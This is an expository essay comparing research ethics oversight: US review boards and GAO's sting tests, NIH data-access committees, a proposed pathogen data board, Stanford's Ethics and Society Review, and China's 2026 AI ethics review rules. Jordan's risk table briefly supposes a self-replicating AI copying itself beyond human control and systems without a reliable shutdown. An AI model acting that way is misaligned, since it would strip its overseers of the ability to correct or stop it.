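Researchers can test whether boards are consistent by comparing how they handle the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports such a comparison for an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers collected their data between 2002 and 2004, while taking the study through review at each site. The boards applied different standards of review, asked for different consent documents and took very different lengths of time.

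Since the study was the same everywhere, the differences must come from the boards or from local conditions. Some differences may be justified, since a clinic where many patients speak little English, for example, needs a different consent form. But local conditions probably don't explain most of the variation, because the clinics belonged to one national health system and the study only observed what they did.

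Comparisons of this kind measure how much boards disagree, but not how often they are wrong. If one board approves a study and another refuses it, at least one has probably made a mistake, but the comparison doesn't show which. Even careful boards will disagree if enough of them review the same study. If each of 43 boards independently had a 2% chance of wrongly refusing a sound study, the chance that at least one would refuse it is 1 − 0.98⁴³, or about 58%.

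Abbott and Grady (2011) gathered the empirical studies of American boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, which they described as the first systematic review of the subject. The studies found that boards differed in their reviews of the same multi-site research, interpreted the federal rules inconsistently, and used inefficient procedures. None measured whether review protects participants.

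The evidence on burden is also thinner than researchers' complaints suggest. Silberman and Kahn found only one kind of research for which review was likely to be burdensome, but that kind, research at several centres that each have their own board, includes many of the largest and most useful medical studies. Delay can also damage the results, because a study that loses its slowest sites may end up with an unrepresentative group of patients.

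### What boards discuss and what they miss

Charles Lidz and colleagues documented the discussions in 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, which the Common Rule requires for approval. Among reviews of studies that posed more than minimal risk, 21% did not discuss ways to reduce that risk.

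Panel members may have considered risks they didn't discuss, since they read the papers beforehand and may have found nothing to argue about. But colleagues can't correct reasoning that members don't state. Consent forms probably get so much attention because any member can improve a sentence, but few can judge the dose of an unfamiliar drug.

GAO tested the boards more directly by sending them a fake study they should have rejected. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that his investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent the protocol to three commercial boards, companies that review research for a fee.

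One board approved the protocol unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe", although the members had never seen the animal studies the protocol mentioned. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check this claim in the FDA's public database. It mainly asked them to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level.

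The other two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal studies, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. A member of one board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had been mistaken in thinking that its members' professional credentials protected the system well. It stopped reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

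GAO's test shows that a board can satisfy the formal requirements, with a full meeting and a unanimous vote, and still approve a dangerous study based on one false statement. The investigators also knew the right answer, which is an advantage over the comparisons between boards. One of the three boards approved the study, but that result can't establish an error rate. GAO deliberately chose boards with light paperwork, and even a random sample of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A regulator could estimate how often boards fail by regularly sending planted studies to many of them.

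GAO also set up a sham board with invented officials and a mailbox in place of an office. It advertised "Fast Approval!" and attracted enquiries from five companies, while a sixth sent it a protocol to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the board without checking any of the information. At the time, three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 related applications for clearance every month. HHS officials told GAO that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

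### Why nobody knows how much harm the boards prevent

These studies measure time, cost, variation and compliance with procedure, but not how many people would have been hurt without the boards, which is what we most want to know. In 2023 GAO found that neither HHS nor the FDA had assessed how well review protects participants, because they had not worked out how to.

The obvious way to test whether review prevents harm is to compare reviewed studies with unreviewed ones. If one participant in 1,000 would suffer serious avoidable harm without review, and review halved that rate, the experiment would need about 47,000 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more in practice, because participants in the same study face the same risks. A country with millions of trial participants could supply that many people,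 but the law requires review for most of these trials, so there can be no unreviewed group.

Records of past decisions are not much help either. When a board refuses a study or asks for changes, nobody finds out how the original version would have affected participants. Investigators may also drop a risky procedure before they apply because they expect the board to object. As more of them do this, the board has less to correct and its reviews appear more pointless.

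It is also unclear how much credit boards deserve when an injury is prevented, because funders, the FDA, the company running the trial and the committees that monitor its results may have helped prevent it. Failures are easier to trace. For example, Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew about them. A single case like this doesn't show how often boards fail or succeed.

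Researchers have also tried to measure the quality of boards with scoring instruments. Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of ten of them. It is hard to show that a board with a high score protects people better than one with a low score, and GAO reported in 2023 that no validated measures existed. A large commercial board could make some progress by randomly assigning studies to its panels and comparing injuries. This would show whether strict panels prevent more harm than lenient ones, but not how review compares with no review.

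Federal inspectors check whether boards follow the rules, but they visit very few. GAO reported that HHS's Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each of the roughly 1,800 organisations that run boards would take 450 to 600 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, although some boards were outside its remit. Neither agency had assessed the risks to find out whether it was inspecting enough boards. GAO recommended that both agencies do this every year and bring experts together to find ways of measuring boards' effectiveness, and HHS agreed.

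### One board for many sites

The government responded to inconsistent decisions by having fewer boards decide. In 2016 NIH announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally supported research involving more than one institution. In 2022 the FDA was considering a similar requirement for the research it regulates.

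A single board removes disagreement between sites and most of the duplicated paperwork, but it also concentrates the risk of a mistake. Suppose each of 43 local boards independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous study. On average, the study will open at about four sites. If one board with the same error rate decides for every site, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that the study opens at all 43. The local boards would also have issued about 39 refusals, any of which might have made the investigators or the other boards reconsider. A single board therefore needs to be better than the boards it replaces. Specialised members and more time for each study may make it better, but requiring a single board does not guarantee either.

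The change favours commercial boards, which have more experience of reviewing for many sites at once. GAO found that their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The number of commercial boards fell over the same period, largely because of mergers partly funded by private equity. GAO calls these boards independent because they do not belong to organisations that conduct or sponsor research, but they depend on those organisations for fees and can lose the next study to another board. A university board can't lose its main client so easily, but most of its members work for the institution that receives the research money.

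This is the basis for the objection that sponsors can shop for a lenient board. If a board approves a bad study 10% of the time, a sponsor who may try five such boards has about a 41% chance of approval from at least one. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews of the same study, but withdrew the idea in 2006. Such a rule would expose a sponsor who goes to a second board after a refusal, but it would not stop one who already knows which board is easiest and starts there.

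The objection is weaker for federally funded research, because the funding agency either names the single board or can reject the one the lead institution proposes. In a trial paid for by a drug company, the company normally chooses the board.

Little direct evidence shows how often companies shop for lenient boards. The companies that contacted GAO's sham board may have wanted only a fast answer, and an honest board can be fast. Senator Warren's office (2023), speaking for lawmakers who had asked for the GAO report, said that private equity takeovers had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. The worry is reasonable. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately once the factories no longer chose or paid them. But there is no way yet to measure how well a board protects participants, so it isn't known whether commercial boards do worse than university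 boards.

### The long-range effects clause and AI research

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, boards weighing risks and benefits should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a study of welfare payments should therefore consider whether the interviews might distress participants, but not whether a future government might use the results to cut the payments.

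Such a clause makes sense because board members have no special skill in predicting politics or technology, and without it they could block research if they disliked where it might lead. The clause also keeps the board's attention on the participants, who carry the immediate risk and have few others to speak for them.

The drawback of this provision is that it treats long-range harms and long-range benefits differently. Boards are also supposed to consider the importance of the knowledge that may result, which usually depends on what people later do with it. A board may therefore count a future vaccine in favour of a virology study but may not count a future weapon against it. Biosafety committees also consider the danger to the surrounding community, but they too are concerned mainly with accidents during the research.

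For AI, the clause matters most when a study has human participants. If a developer paid volunteers to talk to a model and measured how much it changed their political opinions, a board would ask whether the volunteers had consented, whether the developer had deceived them and how it would store their answers. The most serious danger may be that someone later uses the model to manipulate millions of voters, but the clause puts that outside the board's responsibility. Researchers at Stanford later set up a separate review to cover harms to society.

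Much AI research does not reach a review board. The Common Rule covers research in which the investigator interacts with living people or uses their identifiable private information. Training a model on public web pages or testing whether it can break into a computer usually involves neither. Research at private companies is also often exempt from federal review because the government does not fund it and it does not concern a product that the FDA regulates. A company can still hire a commercial board, but the company then decides which studies to submit and what happens after a refusal.

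### Data-access committees and missing appeals

Another kind of committee controls access to data that scientists have already collected. NIH stores genetic data from many research participants, and anyone who wants to use the protected records must apply to a data-access committee of NIH employees, which can refuse the request.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that the committees can take months to answer. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, obscure, or intended to prevent lines of research that the committee dislikes. Rejected applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal. The complaints come from a 2019 article by Katrina Learned and colleagues on obtaining cancer genome data, so they represent the applicants' side. Applicants can't easily tell an arbitrary refusal from a justified one that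 the committee explained badly, which is a reason to require written explanations.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that decisions by many institutional review boards are also hard to appeal. The Common Rule lets an investigator respond to a refusal, but the response goes to the board that refused. An appeal to a separate body would correct some wrong refusals and produce reasons that other committees could follow. It would not correct wrong approvals, because successful applicants have no reason to appeal and the people at risk usually don't know about the decision. Allowing only applicants to appeal may therefore make committees more lenient over time.

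*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes a two-level system to govern data that could help AI models design dangerous viruses. There is some evidence that training data affect what models can do with viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model was then poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people. Further training on human viruses made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

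Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to sort new data into five levels. Most biological data would fall in the lowest level and carry no restrictions. For virus families that could cause a pandemic, the highest level would include data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural virus. Researchers would run their code on such data inside a secure computing system instead of taking copies away.

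Investigators would classify their own data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The board would review the most worrying cases itself, and an independent body would hear appeals. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants.

The sorting rule is the weakest part so far. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns more dangerous skills from measurements of what viruses do, such as how tightly they bind to human cells, than from genetic sequences alone. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if that approach generalises. They also criticise existing research policies for making scientists judge whether an experiment is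 "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, but use the same phrase to define each of their own restricted levels. They leave it to the board to replace these definitions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

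## Stanford's ethics and society review of AI research

By 2019 many people had called for boards to review AI research, but few had worked out who would sit on them or which projects they would review. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) compared the committees that review research on people, animals and recombinant DNA, and concluded that biosafety committees were probably the best model for AI. Stanford University took a different approach in 2020, when it began requiring AI researchers to discuss how their work might harm society before they could receive certain grants.

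### A committee on the biosafety model

Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, wanted each research institution to have a local committee of at least seven people with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one from outside the institution. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak for them, much as veterinarians speak for the animals on animal research committees. Congress would also authorise a federal committee for the riskiest projects.

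Her rule sorts AI programs into four risk groups by how badly they could interfere with human decision-making or welfare and whether countermeasures exist. Software that predicts how well someone will play a video game is in the lowest group. Diagnostic software that could erode doctors' skills is in the second, and a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control is in the highest. Robots and vehicles have a similar scale. The type of review also depends on where the experiment takes place and whether people take part.

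| Review required | Typical project |
|---|---|
| None | Buying a commercial AI system to study it |
| Notice to the local committee before starting | Reverse-engineering an existing low-risk system in a laboratory |
| Local approval | Testing whether an algorithm can respond to signs of stress, without involving any people |
| Local approval, approval by the board for human or animal research, and federal advice | Trying out a self-correcting algorithm on healthy volunteers |
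| Local review and federal advice on containment | Releasing a self-replicating system into a poorly controlled network |
| Local and federal review | Deploying a system without a reliable way to shut it down |

Jordan preferred this model to human-subject boards partly because vague definitions of risk let those boards make very different demands of researchers. Published risk groups would make decisions more predictable. Biosafety committees also dealt with a science whose dangers were very uncertain, had a national body above them for hard cases, and often handled research that might help someone make a weapon. She would keep a short statement of ethical principles from human-subject review, along with a public register of projects like those for clinical trials.

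The national body was already a poor model when Jordan published her proposal, because NIH had ended its reviews of individual trials six months earlier. Her risk groups are also harder to apply than those in biology, because a laboratory can measure how much of a toxin kills a mouse but has no comparable measure of interference with human decision-making. The exemption for studying purchased systems makes less sense now than it did in 2019, because anyone can now buy access to models far more capable than most laboratories could build.

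### How the Stanford review works

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The founders wanted to cover effects on society, which human-subject boards may not consider, and to reach every applicant, including those with little interest in ethics. Most AI research at Stanford needed no board's permission, so they used grants to make people take part. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to release money from its grant competitions only after researchers had completed the review.

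Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with the grant proposal. They describe the risks to the society that the research targets, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. For each risk, they give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how their own design follows that principle. The ESR team added the part about reducing risks because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

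HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. The panel's members come from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two of them read each proposal, one who knows its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern.

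Some proposals go straight back to HAI with a recommendation to fund them. For the others, the researchers must answer the panel's comments, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting. The panel's first comments are anonymous to protect relations between colleagues, and the chairs handle later communication with the applicants. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

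One team wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, which pupils the data would represent, and whether a system designed to keep learners engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, testing them with diverse groups, and consulting experts on educational equity. The panel accepted these commitments.

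A project on sensing stress at work ended with a weaker commitment. The applicants recognised that employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. After meeting one of the chairs, they explained how they would protect their data but didn't say what should happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features and why they mattered. The panel considered this enough for the level of risk, though a company that copies the method can ignore what the papers recommend.

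The review can delay a grant but cannot by itself stop a project. The panel may recommend that HAI deny funding, but HAI makes the final decision. Under Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the later instructions for applicants, HAI's leadership settles any deadlock, and the panel should act as "a coach, not a reviewer".

The panel is not very independent either. In the first year it consisted of Stanford faculty, with no members from the communities the research might affect, and HAI has helped to fund the review. One of the founders, a dean, supervised some of the applicants and panel members, so she stayed out of the data analysis when the team evaluated the first year.

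### What the first-year evaluation found

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, or 39% of the total. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several projects. The panel's support for every proposal could mean the exchanges solved the problems, or that the panel was too willing to accept promises.

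Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and got answers from 23 projects. Interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty also spoke to 16 people from 15 projects. In the survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to submit another project, though 37% of those the panel had not required to respond would submit one only if they had to.

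*Ethics and society review*, the version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. The interval doesn't account for possible differences between the projects that answered and those that didn't. If 58% of the 23 projects that answered changed their design and none of the other 12 did, the share across all 35 would be 38%.

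Definite changes appeared less common in the interviews. Only four of the 16 interviewees could name a specific part of their project that they had changed, although one had refocused the main research question on privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to say but expected the review to influence their work. Five reported no change, and the last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

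All of this evidence comes from researchers describing their own work. Nobody recorded how they thought about ethics before the review or compared them with similar applicants who did not go through it. A few had applied because they liked the idea of the review, and all worked at one university. A better test would ask outside experts to judge the differences between the original and final research plans without knowing which was which. HAI could also randomly assign half of its seed grants to the review, though with 35 projects a year only a very large effect would show up quickly.

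The evaluation also counted the concerns that came up in the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common.

| Concern | Proposals where applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or users that don't represent everyone affected | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for a human-subject board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
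| Misuse, for example by a repressive government | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general, such as lost jobs | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel raised a new concern in 26 of the 35 projects. This is better evidence of the panel's value than the survey because it doesn't depend on the applicants' memory or goodwill. But nobody checked how important the new concerns were, or whether a different panel would have raised the same ones. None of the 14 categories in the full analysis deals specifically with losing control of an AI system, the danger in Jordan's highest risk group.

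The researchers had mixed views on whether the panel should have a veto. Eleven interviewees thought it should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but five of them wanted it to try hard to reach agreement first. Several engineers were more hesitant. One feared that reviewers would start adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit, and another argued that a worrying outcome can make research more important. A medical researcher pointed out that the panel would face no consequences if a project it had approved did harm, and so questioned how much authority it should have.

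### Growth and changes since 2021

According to a letter from its team to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Several of the first applicants had found the instructions too vague, so by then the team had added a list of the most common risks, each with an example of how to reduce it.

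Some of the examples closely resemble promises made by earlier applicants, such as designing educational software to need a teacher's input or explaining a privacy safeguard in papers and talks. The ESR has no list of forbidden projects, but commitments from individual cases have thus become guidance for later applicants.

In a harder case, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that someone could use it to develop poisons. They offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, people in industry and other scientists. They concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and came back for help. The ESR then began developing its own framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

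Misuse seems to come up more often than it used to. Stanford HAI lists it as a risk in 61% of HAI projects, behind bias at 80% and about level with worsening inequality at 60%. Among the first-year seed projects, applicants raised it in ten and the panel added it in eight, so it came up in at most 18 of 35, or 51%. The team may have changed its definitions since then. The letter also does not report how many projects changed because of the review, which would have been more useful to know.

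The review has attracted interest elsewhere. CASBS, the Stanford centre that helped run the ESR, reported in *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022) that a charitable foundation had supported the review's expansion. Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring the review, that several major technology companies were using it as a model, and that the European Commission's ethics service was working with Stanford to learn more. The Commission's interest does not mean it has adopted the review, and all the results above come from Stanford.

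The European Union already had an ethics review for grants. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes the procedure under Horizon 2020, an EU research programme. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues. If a proposal was in line for funding and needed full screening, two or more independent outside experts examined it. Serious or complex cases could go to a deeper assessment. Outside experts are less likely than a Stanford panel to judge their own colleagues.

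American public funders have put more weight on benefits than on harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders such as NSF ask how research will help society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. In its letter, the ESR team urged NSF to ask about harms too, and to recruit reviewers who could assess them.

### Conference review comes after the work

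AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted several others.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) studied whether such flags change the research. The researchers collected 47,893 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference, and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 to a later public version. They then compared the two versions of the parts that the reviewer had objected to. They found no relevant change in 217 papers, mainly changes in wording in 153, and changes to methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), such as removing identifying details or adding safety tests.

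The true effect of the flags could be higher or lower than 17%. The sample leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy the reviewers. Some objections were probably mistaken and deserved no response. But authors may have made some of the 76 changes for reasons unrelated to the flags. The 17% is also not comparable to Stanford's 58%, because the first figure comes from comparing papers and the second from asking researchers about themselves.

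Timing probably explains much of the result. Authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments before a conference reviewer sees the paper. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review the ethics of a project early. Early review would bring conferences closer to Stanford's approach, but a conference can still only refuse to publish a paper and can't stop its authors from releasing their system.

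### Why a condition on grants does not reach companies

The ESR has influence because academics need money and HAI can withhold it. Like NIH's power to withdraw grants, this power doesn't constrain a company that pays for its own training runs. To the objection that the review threatens academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still look for money elsewhere. This is a fair answer, but it also means the review can't stop anyone who has another source of funds.

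All the research the ESR had reviewed by late 2024 was worth about as much as one training run at the American reporting threshold, which Heim and Koessler estimated would cost $70 million in computing. The average ESR proposal was worth about $420,000. Even if every university adopted the same review, few of the grants it covered could pay for training a frontier model.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition of other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent to a grant is an allocation of chips, which every large training run needs. A company could withhold the chips until a committee had reviewed the run, but executives who disliked the committee's answer could release them anyway, much as HAI can fund a project against the panel's advice. An investor or cloud provider could impose the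 condition from outside, but might lose the company's business to a less demanding competitor. A developer that owns its data centres and pays for them out of revenue would need neither, so only a government could impose the condition on it.

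## China's 2026 rules on AI ethics committees

China's government requires ethics review for the development of some AI systems, whoever pays for the work. In spring 2026 ten government bodies issued the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services, which apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews a project before it starts, and can refuse it or stop it after approving it. For three kinds of system, a group of experts that the government convenes also checks the committee's conclusion, and the project normally can't begin unless the experts agree.

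The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the ten departments that issued the Measures. The others include the science and education ministries, the central bank and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*. The Measures are dated 20 March, and the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) reports that they were published and took effect on 2 April. The Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted the full Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026).

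The Measures build on the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), a set of general rules that took effect in December 2023. Those rules cover research on people and animals, as well as any other science that may raise ethical risks. The 2026 Measures adapt the general rules to AI and refer to them for anything not covered, so a developer has to read both.

### Who must have a committee

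The Measures require organisations that work on AI to set up an ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 rules. That article limits the duty to organisations whose research involves "ethically sensitive" fields, a term that neither document defines. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an English translation with commentary, describes the duty as covering every organisation that develops AI. The reference to Article 4 supports the narrower reading, but a cautious company would probably set up a committee anyway.

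A project needs review if it may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The project's leaders assess this first, using a method that the committee writes.

A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It must include both men and women, and some members must come from outside the organisation, though the rules don't say how many. Members serve for up to five years and can serve again. The organisation provides the committee's staff, offices and money, and must take "effective measures" to let it work independently.

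An organisation without a committee, or with one that can't carry out the review, can hire a service centre. Provincial authorities and central government departments may set up these centres within existing organisations. The centres need full-time staff able to carry out reviews. The centres also offer training and advice, and can work on the government's expert reviews, but a centre may not carry out both the original review and the expert review of the same project.

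### What the committee reads and how it decides

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop software that controls temperature and pressure in chemical plants and can shut valves without waiting for an operator. The project leader sends the committee a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, tests, intended users and funding. The application must also include the team's assessment of the ethical risks, its plans for monitoring them and handling emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules.

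The committee first decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list them all in a single request. It then chooses a review procedure.

| Route | Used for | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, small changes that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and routine follow-up | At least two members, chosen by the chair | 30 days |
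| General | Other projects that need review | A meeting of at least five members from the required fields | 30 days |
| Emergency | Work during a public emergency | The committee, under its own emergency procedure | Usually 72 hours |

A simplified review becomes a general one if the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative conclusion. Two members can therefore approve a project but not refuse it, much as in expedited reviews by American human-subject boards. Under the 2023 rules, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, or four votes at a meeting of five. The committee may invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but they can't vote.

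The plant software could cause an explosion, so it goes to a general review. The Measures tell the committee to concentrate on six criteria.

| Criterion | What the Measures ask | A question about the plant software |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the work have scientific and social value, and are the risks reasonable given the benefits? | Will it prevent more accidents than it causes? |
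| Fairness | Are the training data and design reasonable, and do they guard against bias and exploitation? | Does it raise output by cutting workers' rest breaks? |
| Control and reliability | Can users intervene, and can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference? | What does it do when a pressure sensor fails? |
| Transparency | Does the developer disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks? | Can an operator see why it shut a valve? |
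| Accountability | Do logs cover every stage, and are the staff qualified? | Could investigators reconstruct an accident? |
| Privacy | Does the developer protect personal data? | Do the plant's records identify individual operators? |

The fairness criterion mentions "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs connects with the software that ride-hailing and food-delivery companies use to manage drivers and couriers. The committee must also consider whether a project's aims contribute to sustainable development. American human-subject boards are told not to consider the long-range effects of new knowledge when weighing risks, so a Chinese committee has more room to object to a technology's possible effects on society.

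All six criteria are standards, and the Measures set no test scores or thresholds for them. Two committees could read the same file on the plant software and disagree about whether its protection against sensor failure is good enough. MIIT acknowledges in its official explanation of the Measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), that AI companies lack technical methods and tools for governing ethics and that the standards are incomplete.

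The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend this in complex cases if it names the new deadline. It can approve the project, refuse it, or ask for revisions and then review it again. Geopolitechs translates the third option as "approval after modification", which omits the second review that the Chinese text requires. The committee must explain a refusal or suggest what to revise.

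An applicant who disagrees with the committee's decision has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven working days. Three days is very little time to answer a technical objection. The appeal also goes to the same committee that made the decision, a weakness researchers also criticize in American review boards.

After approving a project, the committee must normally check on it at least once every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed. The project leader has to report such changes between checks.

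### The list that triggers expert review

A published list determines which projects also need expert review. It has three entries:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health

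The plant software belongs to the last group. Under the 2023 rules, the committee itself decides whether a project is on the list. If it wrongly decides that a project isn't, the government may never learn of the project. The terms "strongly" and "highly autonomous" are vague enough that such mistakes are easy to make.

These three entries are almost identical to the last three of the seven on the 2023 list. The other four concern biology and medicine, such as research that alters human embryos. MIIT and the science ministry can revise the list as needed, but the AI entries barely changed between September 2023 and March 2026, even though AI systems changed enormously. The list has no compute threshold and does not mention cyberattacks, help with making weapons or loss of human control. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot would probably have to apply because the model can influence public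 opinion, even if its most dangerous ability were something else.

It is also unclear whether a companion chatbot counts as a system that merges human and machine. Han Kun points to separate rules on human-like AI services, issued on 10 April, that deal directly with emotional manipulation. It describes ethics review as the foundation for those rules and for others on robots and virtual people.

Once the committee has given preliminary approval, the organisation applies for expert review. State-owned enterprises under central control and institutions attached to central bodies apply to the relevant national department, and other organisations apply to the province. The authority assembles at least five experts in the technology, ethics and law, none of whom can be members of the original committee. They check whether the committee's conclusion is reasonable and complies with the rules, and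 must reply within 30 days. Two-thirds of all the experts must support the group's opinion.

The committee then makes the final decision "according to" that opinion. A negative opinion stops the project in practice, because the 2023 rules make it punishable to start a listed project that has not passed expert review, although the phrase "according to" could suggest that the committee has some discretion. If the project goes ahead, the committee must normally check on it at least every six months. If the ethical risks change in a major way, the project must go through both reviews again.

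A large exemption lets a project skip expert review if the government already controls it through registration, filing or licensing and that process covers ethics. The Measures name synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services as areas where this may apply. MIIT says the exemption reduces the burden on companies. China already requires public generative AI services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms, so the exemption could exempt much of what the list's entry on public opinion covers.

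Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. If officials merely check that the proof exists, a project could qualify for the exemption from expert review on its own committee's approval alone, with no outsider having examined the ethics. Expert review is also meant to happen before development begins, whereas filing concerns a service for the public. A model built only for internal use isn't filed, so it would still need expert review if it were on the list.

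### From Hangzhou to the province

Suppose the committee accepts the application for the plant software on day 0. On day 25, it asks for a manual override that works even when the software crashes and a plan for testing the software with faulty sensors. The company spends 20 days on the changes. The committee accepts the new version for review on day 45 and gives preliminary approval on day 65.

The province receives the application for expert review on day 70. The experts notice that one operator would supervise six plants at night, so the override might not help if two plants failed together. The company agrees to limit each operator to two plants, and the experts approve on day 100. The committee makes its final decision on day 105. The company then has 30 days to register the project on a national platform.

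The procedure took 15 weeks even though nobody missed a deadline. The 30-day limits don't cover the time the company spends on revisions, and the Measures set no limit for accepting an application or for the committee's final decision. Eight months later, the company wants to use the software at a plant that makes a poisonous gas. This is a major change in risk, so the committee and the experts must both review the project again.

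In a public emergency, the committee would have about 36 hours for its part of the review, because the 2023 rules count the experts' time towards the overall limit of 72 hours. The rules also forbid using an emergency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

### Review time and the pace of new models

A listed project waits 60 days if the committee and the experts each take their full 30 days and nobody asks for revisions. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains an index of AI capability that combines many test results, and between February 2024 and June 2026 the median leading model held first place on it for about 49 days. If a developer finished the world's best model and then waited 60 days to release it, a rival would typically have overtaken it by then.

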